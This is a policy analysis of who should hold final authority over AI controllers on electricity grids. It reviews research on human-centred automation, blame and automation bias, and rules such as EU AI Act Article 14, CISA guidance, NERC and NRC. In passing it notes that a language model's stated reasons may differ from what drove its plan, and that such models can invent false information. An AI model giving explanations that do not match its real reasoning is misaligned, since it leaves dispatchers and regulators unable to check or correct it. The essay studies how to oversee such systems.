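Supporters of human-centred automation, an approach with deep roots in aviation, usually hold that people must have final authority over automatic systems, mainly because people are responsible for the outcome. A captain is responsible for the passengers' safety, so the captain must be able to overrule the autopilot. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher who is responsible for the grid must be able to overrule an AI controller.

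Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that this doesn't hold in every situation, because people have limited capabilities and because authority is tied to responsibility. That tie can support either side. If people should answer only for what they can control, a dispatcher who has half a second to intervene shouldn't answer for the result, even with a formal right to overrule the machine. Responsibility then belongs to whoever decided that the machine should act and set its limits.

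Nuclear regulators withhold final authority from people in some situations. Britain's ONR wants designs that prevent operators from stopping a correctly responding safety system during the first 30 minutes. This is a strong counterexample to the principle that people should always have final authority, but it doesn't show that an AI should have it, since a learned controller is much harder to test.

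A machine that takes over from a person also has to detect whether the person is failing to respond. A silent dispatcher may be on the phone, or may have looked at the overloaded line and decided to leave it alone. A controller that acts at a deadline therefore needs a button for "I have seen this and want no action", so that it doesn't treat a deliberate choice as a failure to respond.

### Coordination and accountability

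In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at RTE, the French transmission operator, argue for keeping people central. They reject a fully autonomous grid because running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which "can only be reasonably achieved by humans today". They acknowledge, however, that full autonomy is tempting as operations become more complex.

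The need for coordination is a stronger reason for human approval when decisions are slow. Several operators share a connected grid, and one company's remedy can cause trouble for its neighbour. During the Iberian incident, Red Eléctrica needed the Portuguese operator's agreement to cut exports. Programs can exchange the data instantly, but someone has to commit each company to a decision that may cost it money. For the fastest events, companies coordinate in advance, for example by agreeing the frequencies at which relays will disconnect customers.

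Accountability doesn't require a person to approve each action. Nobody approves a relay trip, yet a utility can identify the engineer who chose the setting and the manager who signed off on it. It could do the same for the limits on an AI controller. A learned controller's actions are harder to explain than a relay's, because it has no readable rule.

Marot and colleagues also draw on a psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. They compare AI to the fast system and want the operator's slow system to keep control of final decisions. But by their own account, the slow system usually accepts the fast one's suggestions without much thought. If the comparison holds, operators will often accept the AI's proposals in the same way. The comparison also dates from 2020, and current AI models can reason through many problems step by step.

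Marot and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and want operators to keep solving problems by hand. This demands more than a rule that a person must press "accept", because a utility would also have to pay for the practice operators need to use their authority well.

### Surprises, and oversight without insight

Bye argues that people must stay in the loop because some of the assumptions engineers make about a plant will turn out to be false, and unforeseen events will keep occurring. He makes exceptions where the worst case might be acceptable, such as a nuclear battery in a satellite or a remote underground reactor. For normal industrial plants, he expects some form of human oversight to remain necessary.

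Bye's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Bye takes the crashes as a warning against technology that fails to take people into account.

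The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are just as much a warning against relying on a person's formal authority. The pilots had switches that could stop the automatic stabilizer movements, but Boeing had not told the first crew that the system making them existed. The second crew used the switches but could not regain control. A dispatcher with a stop button could be in a similar position if the AI's first few actions have already put the grid into a state the dispatcher doesn't understand.

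Bye also asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" He borrows Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between seeing into an automated system and seeing through it. Seeing into an AI means understanding its inner workings, which Bye doesn't expect to be possible. Seeing through it means understanding the reasons for its conclusions, which he thinks designers might achieve.

The second kind of insight is the useful one for a dispatcher, such as knowing that the AI's fault location is based on a single sensor. But a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its plan, so the dispatcher would still need to see the readings. Reading them takes time, and a dispatcher with ten seconds to respond to a fault can provide formal oversight but gain very little insight.

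Surprises also defeat people. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled, while stress and too much information make people's judgement worse in a crisis. They conclude that neither is sufficient alone, and suggest matching the form of oversight to the task:

| Task | Oversight that Sharma and Pursiainen suggest |
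|---|---|
| Balancing load within milliseconds, or stopping a cascade too fast for people | The AI acts alone within fixed safety limits |
| Steady operation and predicting maintenance needs | The AI acts, and a person can interrupt it |
| Restoring service and reconfiguring the grid | A person must approve each action |
| Large failures and other crises | People set the goals and limits that the AI works within |

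This is a sensible way to organise the choice, but two of the rows don't match how grids already operate. Relays with fixed rules already handle much of what the first row covers. In the third, Duke Energy and other utilities already restore service on local feeders without approval. Sharma and Pursiainen require approval because errors could cause major harm, but that is truer of a transmission grid than of a feeder with a few hundred customers.

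### A human decision with no deadline

Tom Alrich, a consultant, proposes a stricter approach in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*. He thinks four rules would be enough to regulate AI in critical infrastructure:

- An AI may advise on an operational decision but never make it.
- The person may not face a time limit after which the AI decides.
- The AI may not object if the person makes no decision.
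- Company policy may not oblige the person to accept the AI's recommendation.

Relays and other devices that follow fixed rules would still handle anything that must happen within milliseconds, which answers the most obvious objection to human approval, that people are too slow. This is also consistent with the expert panel's recommendation of automatic shunt reactors after the Iberian blackout.

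The second rule can remove the AI's deadline, but the fault must still be dealt with in time. Suppose a line will overheat in eight minutes and the dispatcher is busy with another emergency. Under Alrich's rules the AI must wait, and eventually a relay disconnects the line. The final action is still automatic, and the relay can't take into account whether losing this line will overload the next. An AI that carried out a pre-approved remedy after seven minutes might do better. The case for the rule therefore depends on how many faults are both too complicated for a fixed rule and too fast for a person. If there are few, a utility loses little by following Alrich's rule.

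Alrich's third rule is meant to protect people from "peer pressure" by a language model. Taken literally, it might also rule out a reminder that an overload is still unresolved, which a distracted dispatcher would want. The fourth rule is the easiest to defend. If a manager makes dispatchers justify every rejection in writing but not their approvals, they have a reason to approve, and human approval would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

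His rules also reflect a low opinion of AI, which he considered less intelligent than a nematode worm when he wrote. That view is hard to maintain about the models of late 2026. But general ability doesn't establish how often a model will misjudge a rare grid fault, so the case for caution still holds.

### Who takes the blame?

A person with final authority also tends to get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

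One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the reactor's state and cut back its emergency cooling. That was a serious mistake, but the designers had given them a misleading fault signal, and their training had not prepared them for it.

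Requiring human approval under a short deadline would expose dispatchers every day to blame for acting too quickly or too slowly. If a dispatcher accepts a wrong plan after five seconds, the log shows that a person authorised it. If they take five minutes to check and the transformer burns out, the log records the delay. The utility and the AI's supplier can blame the dispatcher in both cases, although neither gave the dispatcher enough time to do the job.

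Elish's argument leaves open who should have final authority. Operators are sometimes careless, and having to answer for a decision may make them check it. Giving the decision to the AI can also leave nobody clearly responsible; Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Elish's argument implies that a utility should settle who is responsible before an accident. When a fault leaves too little time for a check, the people who set the AI's limits should answer for its actions. When there is time, the log should record how much time the dispatcher had left and what evidence was on the screen, so that investigators can judge whether the dispatcher had a fair chance to check.

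### What operators think

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) asked 15 Nordic grid operators about their changing work. The operators said that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they saw automation as essential. They also worried about stress, the reliability of automation and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

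*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms, includes an example that helps explain why operators want automation. Transmission companies keep power in reserve for when supply and demand differ, and in 2025 operators still activated one important type of reserve mainly by telephone. The companies were automating this while shortening their trading periods from 60 minutes to 15, which quadruples the number of periods in a day. An operator could reasonably be glad to give up the phone calls and still want to make the final decision in an emergency.

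The thesis also describes how the volatile grid has moved operators' work from monitoring towards action, and how further automation may make them passive again. This would cause difficulties when a system fails, so Svensson recommends regular training to ensure that they can still run the grid by hand. She also expects their skills to shift towards fixing bugs and understanding algorithms.

The survey had only 15 respondents, so it can't show how common these views are. It also covers automation in general, not AI with authority to switch lines. Still, it shows little sign of operators defending manual control for its own sake. Their doubts are mostly about whether new tools will work, and a utility could address those doubts with evidence from trials.

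### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, short of bans, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires suppliers to design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The oversight must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context.

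The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires approval before each action. In the same article, lawmakers did require it for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. A user may generally act on such an identification only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. This suggests that lawmakers chose not to impose prior approval on other high-risk systems. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise read the Act as allowing fully automated operation if people can oversee it. An AI controller could therefore act on a fault first, under human veto or even AI operation, as long as its supplier and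 the utility had provided effective oversight.

The Act also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations to people. But awareness is a weak remedy, since many students in the spacecraft experiments followed the aid's wrong diagnosis even though they had been warned.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the utility decides how many proposals each dispatcher handles and how quickly they must answer. The analysis also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can more easily check that a warning exists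 than whether it changes decisions.

### Which grid systems count as high-risk?

For electricity supply, the Act's high-risk category covers AI that a supplier intends to be a "safety component". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this as a narrow gateway. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, convenience or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

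Under the last condition, an AI version of FLISR should count as high-risk if a malfunction could endanger people by energising a fallen line in a garden. This would apply even if the supplier described it as a tool for restoring service efficiently, which sounds exempt. No court or regulator has settled this question, and a supplier could argue that the relays behind the system remove the danger.

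The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples alongside draft guidelines. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown. It excludes from that category a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads, on the grounds that the system doesn't act by itself and so a false warning creates no outage.

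That reasoning leaves out automation bias. A dispatcher who trusts a false warning may switch loads needlessly and cause the problem the tool was supposed to prevent. A missing warning can also do harm, as it did in Ohio in 2003. The examples are also hard to tell apart, since another excluded tool detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the duty on automation bias won't cover many grid tools that only give advice, although it mainly concerns such tools.

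Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, had asked for a narrow high-risk class that covered only AI directly affecting safety components and left out supporting algorithms. Its members have a financial interest in a narrow definition because they would bear much of the cost of compliance. Leaving out supporting algorithms is reasonable for a program that forecasts demand, but less reasonable for one whose recommendations a busy dispatcher will usually accept.

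### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by sector. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* confirms that these include electricity supply. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment in a chemical plant. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

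If a utility puts an AI controller into service before December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only if the controller's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned utility could therefore install a controller in mid-2027 and run it for years without being subject to Article 14. Skipping oversight would still be unwise, and the exemption may not last, because retraining the controller or widening its authority could count as a significant change.

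### CISA's guidance on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most direct advice about AI acting by itself. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

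In their guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI" without a human in the loop. The guidance is voluntary and does not prohibit such control, so a utility may still let an AI act before anyone approves. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. Letting a language-model agent decide by itself to energise a possibly damaged line would go against this advice.

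They would limit AI's active control for safety and because an AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. But waiting for human approval would usually add to the delay, so latency is a better argument for conventional automation than for human approval. They also warn that with AI in active control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". That is a good reason for caution, but also for doubting that an operator can supervise such a system in real time.

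Where an AI changes control logic, CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person steps in. A disagreement between a feeder's relay and its line sensor could be one such trigger. The equipment should also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

Two further recommendations are that companies define before an incident who is responsible for what, and that they log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of human users. Without such a log, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a dispatcher or the software opened a switch.

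### NERC and the state regulators

NERC's mandatory standards for the North American transmission grid were written for human operators. They require utilities to staff real-time positions with certified operators, and define an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel. An AI can't hold the certificate, so a utility couldn't simply replace its dispatchers with AI.

However, the standards let some machines act without waiting for approval. Besides relays, they provide for remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically trip generators, disconnect customers or reconfigure lines. The regional reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it enters service. A confined controller with a known list of triggers might fit this model. An AI that decides which conditions call for action fits it poorly, because nobody has determined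 those conditions in advance.

According to Alrich, NERC acknowledged in a document published in autumn 2024 that utilities will face pressure to use AI for operational decisions. That isn't a ruling on who holds final authority, and NERC's standards wouldn't cover FLISR on an ordinary feeder anyway.

State regulators oversee much of the local distribution equipment, and New York's is still finding out how its utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will assess. The order requests information and sets no rule about human approval, but the answers could show whether any utility already lets AI act on faults.

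### Nuclear regulators

US nuclear rules have long separated automatic protection from operation by people. The NRC requires a reactor's protection system to start automatically when the reactor approaches its limits, so machines already act before anyone approves. Its rules also allow only licensed operators and, in some cases, trainees under their supervision to manipulate a reactor's controls. Those rules were written with unqualified staff in mind, not AI, and they don't clearly settle what an AI connected to the same controls may do. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, so a plant would need to check the current wording.

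The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy, ranging from AI that informs a human's decision to AI that decides without human intervention. The NRC uses the levels to prepare for possible applications, and the plan doesn't approve any of them.

Regulators have become more open to the subject since then. Bye recalls that a few years ago nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together. In March 2026, a session at the NRC's annual conference discussed the idea that "AI and autonomous technologies redefine operational boundaries". Regulators have also taken part in trial exercises through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, but they are still a long way from licensing such technologies.

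### Oversight that needs more time than the fault allows

| Rules or guidance | May an AI act on a fault before a person approves? | When the supervision needs time |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes, with effective oversight | A person must notice the error before overriding or stopping the system |
| CISA's guidance | Yes, but owners should limit this, and language models should not make safety decisions | The operator must respond when the AI reaches an intervention point |
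| NERC's standards | Yes, in an automatic scheme with predetermined conditions | Operators must handle whatever the automatic schemes don't cover |
| NRC's long-standing rules | Yes, for automatic protection, but unclear for an AI at the operator's controls | Licensed operators must act on events outside the protection system's scope |

Article 14 has the most obvious gap. If an AI had been switching Spain's shunt reactors in the 84 seconds before the blackout, a supervisor would have had the right to override it at any point but wouldn't have had time to understand what was happening.

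Pressing the stop button on an AI that controls a machine tool usually makes the machine safe, but stopping an AI while it is relieving an overloaded power line does not make the grid safe. For the grid to reach "a safe state", the supplier would have to provide a conventional program that takes over when someone presses the button, and test the handover while the grid is under stress.

A regulator could interpret the article more flexibly, because it lets suppliers build oversight measures into the system and requires those measures to suit the system's autonomy and context. For fast faults, people could oversee the AI by setting limits beforehand, monitoring it for drift, and reviewing its actions afterwards. That would be more honest than counting a two-second veto as supervision. But this interpretation stretches the requirement for effective oversight while the system is in use, and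 suppliers won't know whether it is acceptable until authorities enforce the rule.

Until then, a utility can avoid much of the uncertainty by using a fixed rule wherever one is enough. The Act isn't aimed at devices that only carry out rules written by people, so a relay that connects a shunt reactor at a set voltage should fall outside Article 14.
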